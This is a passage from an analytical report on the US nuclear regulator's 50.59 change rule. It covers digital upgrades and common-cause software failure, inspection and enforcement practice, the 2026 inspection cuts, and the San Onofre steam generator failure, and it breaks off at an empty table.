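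The proposal replaces a test of results with a test of process. Suppose the licensee in the earlier example adopts the new dose model under an approved program. The calculated dose falls from 50 rem to 35, although nothing in the plant has changed. The licensee can now make a change that adds 26.5 rem, for a total of 61.5. The old model would have given about 88 rem for the same plant, well above the guideline of 75.

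This does no harm if the new model is right, because the old model was exaggerating the dose. But if the new model is wrong, the licensee has used up margin it didn't know it needed. So a lot depends on how well the program catches errors, and especially on whether anyone has tested the model under conditions like those in the accident. Severe accidents are rare, so for some models the evidence will come from small experiments rather than real plants.

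### What the safeguards committee made of it

In its July letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the loss of detailed NRC review for some model changes because, in its view, an approved checking program makes up for it. But it described the approach as one for models of low or medium risk. In its own explanation of the provision, the NRC sets no such limit and asks only for checks that match the risk. The final rule or its guidance should settle whether the approach covers high-risk models, because an undetected error would be worst in those.

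The committee and the NRC also disagreed about who would benefit. The NRC expects the programs to be especially useful for advanced reactors, which often have little experimental data when first licensed. Their owners could improve the models as the reactors produced data, without a full NRC review each time. The committee thought the programs were more likely to attract established vendors, which have long operating records and plenty of test data, and that advanced reactor companies might struggle to meet the requirements. It thought the draft guidance was largely about existing plants and suggested broadening it.

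The committee has the better argument for a new design's first years, because the developer doesn't yet have the data to validate its model. The NRC's argument becomes stronger once the reactor has run for a while, but by then the developer needs an approved program that sets out in advance how much new data justifies a revised model.

The committee also asked for a clearer definition of "modeling and simulation". It understood the term to include traditional safety calculations, probabilistic risk assessments, structural analyses and digital twins, which are computer replicas of real equipment. A term this broad covers tools that a licensee could use for very different decisions.

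Elsewhere in the July package, the NRC took a more cautious approach to models of emergency core cooling. Licensees that choose its proposed new cooling rules would have to report errors in these models, and changes to them, at least once a year. For a significant error or change, they would have 60 days to send the NRC a report with a schedule for redoing the analysis. Licensees would still be responsible for their models, but the NRC would learn fairly quickly that a model's results had changed.

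### Why software can defeat backups

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent systems at once. For example, contaminated fuel can disable a pair of diesel generators. Software is especially vulnerable because every copy of a program is identical. If an unusual combination of sensor readings makes one copy freeze, the same readings will freeze the others.

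A digital upgrade can therefore make each device more reliable but the plant less safe. Suppose two analog controllers each fail once in 100 attempts, for unrelated reasons. They fail together once in 10,000 attempts. The licensee replaces them with digital controllers that each fail only once in 1,000 attempts, but always because of an error in the program they share. They now fail together once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as before.

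The figure of one in 1,000 is also very hard to establish for real software. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of thousands of similar valves. Software fails because its programmers handled some situation wrongly, not because it wears out, and nobody knows how many of those situations remain or how often the plant will produce one.

Testing helps but is not enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic tests with no failures. Strictly speaking, they would have to repeat those tests after every revision, since fixing one error can introduce another.

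In a May 2019 draft of its guide, the NRC said it had not reviewed or endorsed any consensus method for determining how likely a common-cause software failure is. Licensees instead write a "qualitative assessment" arguing that the likelihood is "sufficiently low". They might argue that a device is simple enough to test in every state, or that the same product has run for years elsewhere without trouble. The NRC judges these arguments case by case.

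### Guidance for digital upgrades

The industry and the NRC have been revising the guidance on digital upgrades since the 1990s. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research organization, published the first guide in 1993, and the NRC endorsed it in 1995. After the 1999 rewrite of the change rule, the industry updated the guide as NEI 01-01, which the NRC endorsed in November 2002 in Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22.

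Licensees used NEI 01-01 for the next decade and a half. NRC inspectors found that some of them did and documented the engineering work inconsistently, and also found problems with the written evaluations against the eight criteria. In response, the NRC issued a supplement to the 2002 notice in May 2018, explaining how to prepare a qualitative assessment. As of the 2021 guide, this supplement was the only guidance the NRC had accepted as a technical basis for calling a common-cause software failure sufficiently unlikely.

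In draft replies to public comments, NRC (2020) said the supplement was not meant for replacing the systems that shut the reactor down and start the emergency equipment, or the logic inside them. Such replacements would probably raise further issues. A licensee that wanted to computerize those systems without an amendment would therefore have to justify the change without the supplement, which would be difficult.

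The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote Appendix D to NEI 96-07, a guide to applying the change rule to digital equipment, and in January 2019 asked the NRC to endorse it. The NRC did not do so until June 2020, mainly because the two organizations disagreed about criterion 6.

### One failure and three possible answers

Under criterion 6, engineers must decide whether a malfunction could have a different result from any in the safety analysis report. When several devices share software, the answer depends on where the engineers look for the result.

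Suppose two fans, each with its own analog controller, cool a room of electronics that control emergency pumps. The plant's safety analysis report covers the failure of one fan. The licensee wants to install identical digital controllers, and its engineers can't rule out a software error that stops both fans. They calculate that the room would then reach 112 degrees Fahrenheit, which is below the report's limit of 120.

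| Level of comparison | Result in the report | Result after the upgrade | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fan | The fan stops | The fan stops | No |
| The cooling system | One fan keeps running | Both fans stop | Yes |
| The safety analysis | The room stays below 120 degrees | The room stays below 120 degrees | No |

Under the original NEI 96-07, engineers had to check whether the report had evaluated the malfunction for the component or for the whole system. Two plants with the same fans could reach different answers because their reports described the failure differently.

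Appendix D moved the comparison to the safety analysis. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that a "result" in criterion 6 reasonably means the result of a safety analysis, wherever that analysis appears in the report. It pointed out that engineers already read the criterion on accident consequences this way. It warned that without some limit, licensees would not know which of the many results in a long report to check, and the uneven decisions that the 1999 rewrite was meant to end would return.

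The NRC's staff objected that criterion 6 refers to the whole safety analysis report, not just the analyses in it.

### The radiation monitors

The disagreement was clearest over an example in Appendix D, a hypothetical upgrade of the monitors that measure radiation in a plant's rooms and hallways. A shared software error might make all the new digital monitors fail together. The Nuclear Energy Institute's first version concluded that such a failure could not produce a different result, because no safety analysis relied on the monitors or considered their failure.

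The NRC rejected this reasoning in its 2019 draft. Without an earlier analysis, nobody knows whether the result would be the same. The staff wanted the licensee to search the entire report for any malfunction of the monitors and compare the new failure with whatever it found.

The agency's logic was right, because the institute's reading would make the equipment that a report covers least the easiest to change. The same weakness had troubled the NRC in the 1990s. The institute still had a fair practical point, because a report may mention thousands of devices whose failure would hardly matter.

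The staff also worried about the example's note on reliability. According to the note, whether the monitors were acceptable depended on their reliability, and reliability belongs under criterion 2. A reader could have concluded that common-cause failure was only a question of likelihood and that criterion 6 didn't apply to it.

### The compromise of 2020

In May 2020 the Nuclear Energy Institute submitted a revised Appendix D with a two-part test for software failures that a licensee cannot show to be sufficiently unlikely. An upgrade that could fail this way needs a license amendment if it invalidates a basic assumption behind the earlier evaluations, or if the existing safety analysis no longer covers the worst outcome. The NRC endorsed the revised appendix that June in the second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187.

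One such basic assumption is that a safety system can still do its job after any single failure. The two fans would probably fail this part of the test, because one software error could now stop both. The licensee would need an amendment even though the room would stay 8 degrees below its limit.

The meaning of "basic assumption" was still unsettled a month before the guide came out. In a May 2020 draft, the NRC tied it to the range of conditions for which the agency had approved the calculation method, and also mentioned redundancy, diversity and defense in depth. By 2021 the agency instead defined it by the functions that equipment must perform for the design to be adequate, and left questions about calculation methods entirely to criterion 8. The later definition is easier to apply, but it no longer mentions diversity, the usual defense against a shared software error.

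For the other part of the test, engineers can compare the new outcome with the acceptance criteria in the report, such as the 120-degree limit. The outcome has to meet every criterion that applies. If the report doesn't give a limit, engineers can't use one from NRC regulations instead, because the rule requires a comparison with the plant's own report. If they can't clearly identify the criteria there, they can't use this comparison.

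The industry got most of what it wanted, because a licensee can now use up the margin between the old outcome and the limit. An anonymous commenter asked whether an upgrade with a possible common failure could go ahead if it might bring the fuel closer to melting. The NRC replied that a licensee may reduce the margin to fuel damage without approval as long as the existing analysis still describes worse conditions. The licensee needs an amendment if the new conditions would be worse than those in the analysis.

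### Screens, operators and a comparison with Boeing

Digital upgrades often replace dials and switches with computer screens. NEI 96-07 originally treated any change to the controls that operators use as adverse, so such changes always needed a written evaluation. The later digital guides let engineers screen out a new display if it doesn't harm a design function.

The NRC issued the third revision of its guide in June 2021 mainly to correct a possible misunderstanding of an example in Appendix D. In that example, operators took longer to respond with the new display, but the change still screened out. A reader might have thought that a specialist's opinion that the response was still "timely" was enough. The NRC clarified that a slower response generally needs an evaluation, unless it stays within a response time already given in the report. The same reasoning let the diesel generator start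 in 12 seconds instead of 10.

The anonymous commenter also wanted the NRC to wait for the investigation of the Boeing 737 crashes. The commenter cited a newspaper report that regulators had not assessed a late change to the aircraft's automated controls, and asked why the NRC would let old reactors install computer controls without any review. The NRC answered that the aviation process concerned new approvals, while the change rule applies to plants it has already licensed. It added that licensees must document their reasons and that inspectors periodically check the work.

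The legal distinction is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the concern. In both cases a company judges that a software change is minor, and the regulator may not look closely until the system is in use. The reply is stronger when it points out that a licensee must justify its judgment in writing against fixed criteria, and that the 2018 supplement excludes the reactor's most important protection systems.

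### Components that learn

Regulatory Guide 1.187 treats updates to existing digital equipment as modifications, but it has no separate provisions for machine learning, in which a program derives its behavior from data. Under the general rules, a licensee would screen the retraining of an installed machine-learning component like any other digital change.

A program that only warns maintenance staff about unusual pump vibrations would probably screen out if no design function depended on it. A program that controls a safety valve would be much harder to assess. Retraining can alter its response to any combination of readings, so engineers could not limit their checks to the changed part, as they might with ordinary code. If they installed the same retrained program on every valve, they would also have to reassess the risk of common-cause failure after each retraining.

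Criterion 8 would be just as awkward to apply to a learned model that predicts fuel temperatures in a safety analysis. After retraining, the model might predict higher temperatures for some accidents and lower ones for others. The licensee could not call the new results conservative for every accident, and would need an amendment unless the differences were negligible.

The proposed checking programs come closest to a solution that could suit a model its owner retrains every year. The NRC wants to let owners of advanced reactors update their methods with operating data, without a full review each time, if they follow an approved process. But 50.221 covers only modeling and simulation, so the licensee with the retrained valve controller would still have to show that a shared software failure was sufficiently unlikely or pass the two-part test.

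## Records, reports and inspection after the change

When a licensee decides that a change meets none of the eight criteria, anyone checking that decision later must rely mostly on the written evaluation. The regulation requires the evaluation to give the basis for concluding that no amendment was needed, so just answering "no" to each criterion would not be enough. Under the NRC's inspection guidance, the engineers should identify the equipment and accident analyses that the change affects, work out what would happen if the changed part failed, and explain how they applied the criteria. Most plants' technical specifications also require an on-site group to review proposed changes that affect safety.

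### What the licensee keeps and what it sends

The licensee must keep records of physical changes until the license ends, which can take 60 years or more. It can discard records of procedure changes, tests and experiments after five years. The shorter period is a weakness, because a procedure can stay in use for decades. The early fuel offloads at Millstone, for example, began in 1974 and continued until 1991. If someone had evaluated them at the start, a five-year rule would have let the company discard the evaluation in 1979.

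The licensee also sends the NRC a report at least every 24 months that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. For a new plant with a combined license, the report is due at least every six months until the NRC finds that the plant is ready to operate.

An entry for the replacement valve from the first section might be one paragraph. It would identify the valve, note that the new one closes in twelve seconds instead of ten, and give the old and new radiation doses, along with the licensee's conclusion that the increase is minimal. A reader could not check the dose, because the calculation stays in the licensee's files. At five evaluations a year, a two-year report for one reactor would have about ten entries and would omit the roughly 940 changes that the engineers had screened out over the same period.

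### How inspectors choose what to read

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They work at the site every day, so they often know which projects have caused trouble. Seven of their offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, which the NRC called an improvement on earlier years.

Engineering specialists from the NRC's regional offices do most of the detailed reviews of changes. In 2006 they had to read at least five to seven evaluations per site, depending on the number of reactors, plus some screenings. The NRC has reorganized these inspections several times since.

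| Inspection | Interval | Evaluations and screenings read per site | Hours per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated inspection of changes (2016 edition) | 3 years | At least 18 | 86–106, all on changes |
| Comprehensive engineering inspection (2025 edition) | 4 years | 7–19 | About 420, on all engineering |
| Current engineering inspection (from July 2026) | 3 years | No minimum | 175–210, on all engineering |

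The NRC designed a dedicated inspection, Inspection Procedure 71111.17T, for the change rule. An agency working group later argued for combining it with other engineering inspections so that one team could follow a design change from start to finish. The combined inspection began in 2023, and by 2025 the NRC had cut its team from seven people to six. The combined inspection's successor normally uses two or three people for two weeks.

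To choose a sample, the inspectors can ask the licensee for a list of its screenings and evaluations from the past four years. The list gives little more than titles, and the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) warned that such lists may not show how complex a change is. It told inspectors to look through a number of changes before choosing a sample, to prefer those complex enough to affect the license or the design basis, and to consider temporary modifications and decisions about degraded equipment. The inspectors also gave priority to equipment whose failure would raise the core damage frequency by 30 percent or more.

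For each change they select, the inspectors check whether the licensee screened it correctly, whether the evaluation supports its conclusion, and whether the technical specifications had to change. They also compare the updated safety analysis report with the previous version to see whether the licensee recorded the change.

The NRC's current inspection procedure, *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), allows about five hours for each evaluation or screening, compared with 44 for a thorough review of one piece of equipment. Of its five sample plans, each about 175 hours long, three include one review under the change rule and two include none. These counts somewhat understate the attention to changes, because several plans also cover plant modifications, and inspectors can check the screening during that work.

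By the NRC staff's estimates, a two-reactor site produces about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations in three years. A team that spent all 175 hours reading these documents, at five hours each, could read every evaluation but only five screenings. Following one of the sample plans, the team would read at most one document.

### What the inspections found

The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) gives national figures for the dedicated inspection over five years.

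| Year | Changes sampled | Inspection hours | Findings | Findings per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 797 | 4,879 | 22 | 2.8 |
| 2014 | 658 | 3,927 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 2015 | 680 | 4,362 | 29 | 4.3 |
| 2016 | 780 | 4,559 | 26 | 3.3 |
| 2017 | 461 | 2,022 | 6 | 1.3 |

None of the 94 findings rose above the lowest grade. Until December 2016 the inspection also covered permanent plant modifications, so some of the earlier findings probably did not involve the change rule.

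The low rate could mean that licensees apply the rule well, but it also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look. In December 2016 the NRC cut the inspection from two weeks to one, and the number of findings fell by more than three quarters the next year. Part of the drop must come from moving modifications to another inspection. But representatives of the NRC's regional offices blamed the shorter inspection, saying it was difficult to inspect effectively in one week.

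The differences between regions are even harder to explain by the quality of licensees' work. In 2013, inspectors in Region I, in the Northeast, reported 0.3 findings per 100 samples, while those in Region III, in the Midwest, reported 5.8, nearly 20 times the rate. The regions probably differed in what they considered worth reporting, a problem the NRC later tried to fix with training.

### Grades and penalties

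The NRC rates most inspection findings at power reactors by their estimated effect on risk, using colors that run from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red. This works badly for the change rule. If a licensee skips a required amendment and the change turns out to add no risk, the licensee has still made a decision that belonged to the NRC and deprived the public of notice and a possible hearing.

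The agency therefore treats such a breach as potentially affecting its ability to oversee the plant. It handles these cases through "traditional enforcement", which it also uses for willful violations and those with actual safety consequences. Violations get a severity level from I, the most serious, to IV. The NRC generally treats Level IV violations as "noncited", according to *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

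The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), a routine inspection report on a California plant, for example, lists five noncited violations of other requirements, including a failure to promptly correct a buildup of gas in an emergency water system. For each violation, the inspectors described the error and noted that the company had entered it in its corrective action program, which it uses to track and fix problems. The company had 30 days to contest the violations, and the NRC did not fine it for them.

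The maximum fine in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), so a violation that lasted a year could in theory cost $136 million. In practice, a licensee that writes a bad evaluation is more likely to have to redo it, and perhaps apply for the amendment it should have sought, than to be fined. Dominion paid no fine even though its incorrect screening contributed to the loss of outside power at Millstone in 2014.

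The NRC rarely takes serious enforcement action of any kind. It took 71 "escalated" actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, across all its rules and everyone it regulates, including individuals. A licensee probably worries more about a long shutdown, like the one at Millstone in the 1990s, than about a fine.

### What the public can contest

A person who objects to a license amendment can ask for a hearing, but when a licensee makes a change on its own authority, there is no application to object to.

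The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, tried to get a hearing in 2014. It argued that the owner of the St. Lucie plant in Florida had misapplied the change rule when it replaced the steam generators at Unit 2, and that the replacement required a license amendment. The NRC's staff answered that nothing a licensee does under the rule can amount to an amendment, and that nobody can challenge a 50.59 analysis in a hearing on a license.

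In April 2014, the commissioners refused to stop the reactor from restarting after refueling. In December they also denied the group a hearing, because the NRC had not issued an amendment in fact or in effect. They sent the group's safety concerns to the staff as a petition for enforcement action, often called a 2.206 petition after the regulation that allows it. The Federal Register (2015) published a notice about the petition in October 2015, 18 months after the commissioners' first refusal.

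The NRC's position makes legal sense, since a hearing concerns an agency action and here the agency had taken none. But it leaves the public worst off when a licensee wrongly decides that a change needs no amendment, because that mistake also removes the hearing at which someone could have pointed it out.

Anyone can file a 2.206 petition, but the NRC's staff decides how to respond, and the petitioner doesn't get a trial-like hearing before the agency's judges. The petitioner also has to know about the change, and the licensee's summary may arrive two years later and doesn't cover screenings. George Galatis could petition about the fuel offloads at Millstone because he knew about them from working for the company.

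### Less inspection from 2026

Congress told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and Executive Order 14300 also directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the agency told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the average.

King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, later proposed much larger cuts in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Routine inspection at a typical site would fall 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, and engineering inspection would fall from 280 hours a year to 175. King also proposed dropping the resident inspectors' separate procedure for plant modifications and dividing its contents among other inspections.

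His main argument was that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the early 2000s. These trends are good evidence that the plants are well run, but weaker evidence that licensees' evaluations are sound, because a bad evaluation may have no visible effect until an accident tests the equipment. King acknowledged that without large teams studying a plant's design, "some latent issues may be missed".

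The commissioners approved the package on March 25, 2026, and went further on engineering by scheduling the 175-hour inspection every three years instead of every year. In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy told their NRC colleagues that this averages about 58 hours a year. Engineering inspection has therefore fallen by nearly four fifths. The commissioners kept a team inspection of licensees' corrective action programs, which King had wanted to fold into the resident inspectors' work, but cut the team from four people to two.

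One commissioner, Crowell, had argued against the longer interval. In *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he called an annual engineering inspection essential and wanted no further cuts until the NRC had studied the effect of the first cuts. He pointed out that the agency was replacing a program that it had started only in 2023 and had not yet evaluated. He also thought the coming changes to NRC regulations might make inspections of plant modifications more important.

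Crowell was right about the timing. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wants inspectors to focus at first on the defense-in-depth judgments that licensees would make under the July 2026 proposal. Unless the NRC adds time, inspectors would have to fit this work into the same 175 to 210 hours every three years. The agency plans to review the new engineering inspection after 24 months, when about a third of the sites may not yet have had one.

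The NRC also raised the threshold for reporting a finding. Under King's proposal, an error that reduces a system's safety margin but leaves the system able to work would generally count as minor, and inspectors would not document it. Traditional enforcement has its own severity levels, so the effect on violations of the change rule is uncertain. But lost margin is often the first sign of a bad evaluation. Crowell noted that some problems will now appear only in the licensee's own corrective action program, where they are harder for outsiders to see.

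Most plants will get only this routine program unless something goes wrong. According to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025. In September 2026, the NRC proposed further reductions in routine reporting and recordkeeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), but the published outline does not mention the reports that the change rule requires.

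### What a later sample can catch

Inspectors are best at catching weak arguments in written evaluations. There are few evaluations, the reasoning is written down, and a specialist can often tell in a few hours whether it addresses the right accident. In Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), an NRC working group credited engineering inspections with finding hidden defects that routine tests would not reveal. For example, a pump can pass its monthly test but still fail in the heat of an accident. One bad evaluation may also reveal a wider problem, such as poor training, that the licensee can then look for in its other work.

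Wrong screenings are much harder to find. If 1 percent of a site's screenings were wrong and inspectors picked five at random, they would have about a 5 percent chance of finding even one mistake. Choosing by risk and complexity improves the odds, but a wrong screening tends to make a change look simple, which gives inspectors a reason to pass over it.

Some changes, like the early fuel offloads at Millstone, never appear on the list. Resident inspectors have a better chance of noticing these because they can compare the crews' daily work with the safety analysis report.

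Inspectors can also read the document that contains an error and miss it, as they may have done at San Onofre in 2009. In five hours, an inspector can follow an argument but can rarely redo a complicated calculation.

Even an inspection that finds a problem may come too late. When inspections are three years apart, an average of 18 months passes before a team can review a change. Millstone lost its outside power 17 months after Dominion removed the line detection system.

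By the time inspectors find a mistake, the licensee has usually paid for the new equipment and may have scrapped the old. The NRC can still order the licensee to undo the change, but the agency will be under pressure to accept a better justification instead. A reviewer who sees the change before installation can ask for a different design while redesign is still cheap.

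## The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known failure of the change rule happened at San Onofre, a nuclear plant on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Its operator and main owner, Southern California Edison, replaced the plant's four steam generators and concluded that most of the project needed no prior approval. One of the new generators leaked less than a year after its reactor restarted, and neither of the plant's two working reactors ran again.

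### The old generators and the new ones

Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through a steam generator's tubes and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water escapes into the steam system, which can carry it out of the containment building.

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984. Each had two steam generators, while most reactors built by Westinghouse, another manufacturer, have three or four. San Onofre's generators therefore had to be among the largest in the world, according to *Steam Generator Failures at San Onofre*, an analysis on the website of the environmental group Friends of the Earth.

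The original generators were wearing out well before the reactors' licenses expired in 2022. Edison expected to spend about $680 million on replacing them, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). In September 2004 it hired the Japanese company Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the new ones. They were the same height and width as the originals but differed in other ways:

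| | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Combustion Engineering | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries |
| Weight | 620 tons | 643.6 tons |
| Tubes per generator | 9,350 | 9,727 |
| Tube material | Alloy 600 | Alloy 690 |
| Tube wall | 0.048 inches | 0.043 inches |
| Supports for the upper tubes | Diagonal bars and vertical straps | V-shaped anti-vibration bars |
| Central support column | Yes | No |

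Most of these differences were meant as improvements. Alloy 690 resists cracking better than the old alloy. In the old design, fast flow near the central column tended to make tubes rub against the diagonal bars, so the new design left out both the column and the bars. An NRC special inspection team later noted that such features were common in replacement generators.

Edison also had some warning about Mitsubishi's design work. After an audit in November 2004 and an inspection in March 2005, it put Mitsubishi's design controls under extra oversight. Two more audits found further problems, and Edison did not lift the oversight until May 2006.

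### How Edison applied the rule

In June 2006, Edison told the NRC it intended to replace the generators under 50.59. Critics later argued that the company chose this route before it knew whether the design qualified. Fairewinds' *San Onofre Steam Generator Failures Could Have Been Prevented* quotes a trade magazine article that called avoiding prior approval "the major premise" of the project.

In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (2015), three senior NRC officials, Dapas, Dean and Tracy, saw nothing wrong with designing a change to avoid an amendment. The industry guide, NEI 96-07, explicitly lets a licensee redesign a change until it no longer needs approval. The officials are right about the rule, and a licensee that redesigns a change to meet the criteria may well end up with a safer one. But Edison's plan also gave its engineers a strong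 reason to conclude that the change needed no amendment.

Edison did not treat the project as a "like-for-like" replacement, which in the industry means an identical part, although some news reports called it that. It screened the change, wrote an evaluation, and applied for license amendments covering the peak containment pressure after an accident and the technical specifications for inspecting and repairing tubes. The NRC therefore reviewed those changes in advance, but not the design of the generators as a whole.

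Edison's screeners concluded that only three changes needed an evaluation, and all three were to methods of evaluation:

- Engineers had calculated stresses in the reactor's cooling system with a computer program called ANSYS. For the new generators they used another program, ABAQUS.
- They based the earthquake analysis of the parts inside the reactor vessel on a different technical report.
- To work out how thin the tube walls could safely become, they replaced one program with hand calculations, stopped using another, and combined several accidents that the original analysis had treated separately.

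In the evaluation, Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth, on methods. It justified the switch to ABAQUS by reporting that the two programs' results on sample problems agreed within 1 percent. That would support a change to one element of a method. But if ABAQUS counted as a different method, the NRC had to have approved it for the intended application, and Edison did not say whether it had.

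The calculation that later proved wrong was not among the three. It concerned how fast steam and water would flow past the tubes.

### The leak of January 31, 2012

Unit 2 returned to power with its new generators in April 2010, and Unit 3 followed in February 2011. At 3:05 p.m. on January 31, 2012, a radiation alarm alerted Unit 3's operators to a leak in one of the generators. The operators estimated the leak at 75 gallons a day, half of what the license allowed, but it was growing quickly. They shut the reactor down at 5:31 p.m. and isolated the generator half an hour later. Edison estimated the radiation dose to a member of the public at 0.0000452 millirem, less than a millionth of the annual limit.

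The leak came from a single tube, but Edison inspected every tube in Unit 3 and found that more than 100 had been rubbing against neighboring tubes. Contractors pressure-tested the 129 most suspect tubes. Eight, all in the leaking generator, failed the test, which meant they could have burst in some accidents.

Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling. Inspectors had found mostly ordinary wear, but small retainer bars had also vibrated against six tubes and worn through 90 percent of one tube's wall. They found no tube-to-tube wear at first, even when they reanalyzed the data after the leak in Unit 3. A more sensitive probe then revealed it in two tubes, each worn about 14 percent of the way through its wall.

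| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation since replacement, in full-power years | About 1.7 | About 1 |
| Tubes worn by other tubes | 2 | More than 100 |
| Tubes pressure-tested | 1 | 129 |
| Tubes that failed the test | 0 | 8 |

### The faulty flow model

The tubes wore out because of fluid-elastic instability. When steam and water flow past a tube fast enough, a slight movement of the tube alters the flow, which pushes the tube further. The vibration grows until the tube hits the next one, which at San Onofre was a quarter of an inch away. Steam makes the problem worse because it dampens vibration less than water does.

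Near the top of the new generators, where the tubes bend, the flow was fast and contained very little liquid water. The anti-vibration bars also did not press firmly enough on the tubes to hold them still. The NRC's special inspection team thought manufacturing changes might have left larger gaps between the bars and the tubes in Unit 3, which would explain why its damage was much worse.

Mitsubishi had predicted the flow with its own computer model, FIT-III. According to a 2013 NRC inspection report, Mitsubishi did not properly adjust the model's flow speeds for the triangular pattern of the tubes. The speeds it used were too low, so the design seemed to have a margin against vibration that it lacked.

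Edison's staff questioned the model and its results many times during the design work, but the company eventually accepted the design. Outside experts hired by Mitsubishi also raised concerns about FIT-III, and Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all of them.

Both companies denied knowing about the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (2013). Mitsubishi admitted that a mistaken input had made the steam appear slower than it was, but said the error had not caused the failure. It also argued that the design changes the companies had considered before installation would not have made much difference. In Atomic Insights' *San Onofre steam generators*, a pro-nuclear blogger described the failure as an honest mistake by skilled engineers. It may well have been, but the unresolved doubts about FIT-III show that the companies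 had chances to catch the mistake.

In December 2013 the NRC cited Edison for violating quality assurance rules by failing to verify the design. It rated the failure white for Unit 3, meaning low to moderate safety significance, and green for Unit 2. It found only a minor violation of 50.59 itself, for an inadequate explanation of the switch to ABAQUS.

### The fight over restarting

On March 27, 2012, the NRC sent Edison a confirmatory action letter, which records what a licensee has agreed to do about a problem. Before either reactor could restart, Edison had to explain how it would prevent further damage. In October it proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days and then inspecting the tubes again.

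Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC that June, arguing that Edison had broken the change rule by replacing the generators without a license amendment. It also argued that the process for approving a restart amounted to a license amendment, so the public was entitled to a hearing. The commissioners sent the first argument to the agency's staff as a petition for enforcement action and the second to a licensing board, a panel of the agency's judges.

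Meanwhile, NRC staff asked Edison to show that Unit 2's tubes would be strong enough at full power, which the license still allowed. Edison responded in April 2013 by requesting a license amendment to cap the reactor at 70 percent power.

On May 13, 2013, the licensing board agreed with Friends of the Earth that the restart process was in effect a license amendment. On June 7, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. Its formal letter to the NRC did not give a reason. The commissioners then vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made the dispute moot, so the ruling set no precedent.

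Dapas and colleagues argued in 2015 that the NRC had used the letter properly. They said such a letter only brings a plant back into compliance with its existing license, and that the public has a right to a hearing only if the agency expands the licensee's operating authority or otherwise changes the license. The Nuclear Energy Institute warned that allowing hearings on these letters would discourage licensees from agreeing to them.

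Edison's request for a 70 percent cap gives Friends of the Earth's argument some support, because it suggests the restart plan did not fit the existing license. The NRC could reply that the request would have gone through the normal amendment process, which has its own opportunity for a hearing. Because the plant closed, nobody found out whether that process would have been enough.

### What the inspector general found

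The NRC's inspector general interviewed 30 agency employees and four current or former Edison employees. In an October 2014 report, he concluded that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's screening and evaluation.

Three NRC inspectors had visited San Onofre from August 24 to September 4 of that year, just before crews began installing Unit 2's generators. They sampled 35 items, including the paperwork for the new generators, and reported no problems. The inspector assigned to that paperwork had joined the NRC straight from college and was on about his second such inspection. He recalled spending two or three days on the paperwork. Another team member was still in training.

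The inspector general later asked two NRC branch chiefs with long experience of the rule to read the same paperwork. They found unsupported claims, such as that the new materials were a "vast improvement". They also found that Edison had redone some analyses to show that the generators still met their requirements. The guidance requires such changes to be treated as adverse, and Edison had not done so. One of the branch chiefs would have told Edison that its documentation was inadequate, possibly in time for the company to correct it before installation. But he also thought the inspection program allowed too few hours for a good review.

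The inspector general's staff compared Edison's screening with the safety analysis report and found at least 14 changes to methods of evaluation that the screening did not list. The NRC replied that it did not have enough information to tell whether Edison should have listed them. Some might have screened out, and the rule does not require licensees to keep records of changes that screen out.

More importantly, a member of the 2012 special inspection team found that the safety analysis report did not describe the flow model for the original generators. Legally, using FIT-III, the flow model that turned out to be wrong, therefore did not count as a departure from a method in the report, and criterion 8 did not apply to it. Edison had to justify its choice of stress programs but not its use of FIT-III.

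The NRC also did not check the report carefully. San Onofre submitted six updates between 2001 and 2011, and the agency could document reviews of only two. In a sample of 21 plants, NRC project managers had reviewed just five updates within the 90 days their guidance allowed. Two project managers described these reviews as a low priority.

The inspector general also criticized the NRC's investigation after the leak. The agency had accepted the switch to ABAQUS because it had approved the program for "similar" applications elsewhere, although the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. The inspector responsible admitted that his approach was "probably flawed". Dapas and colleagues still considered the violation minor because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would ever have required approval.

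### Whether the replacement needed an amendment

The senior officials who spoke to the inspector general disagreed about whether Edison had needed a license amendment and whether the NRC would have found the problem if it had reviewed one. The NRC's Region IV office oversaw San Onofre.

| Official | Was an amendment needed? | Would a review have found the problem? |
|---|---|---|
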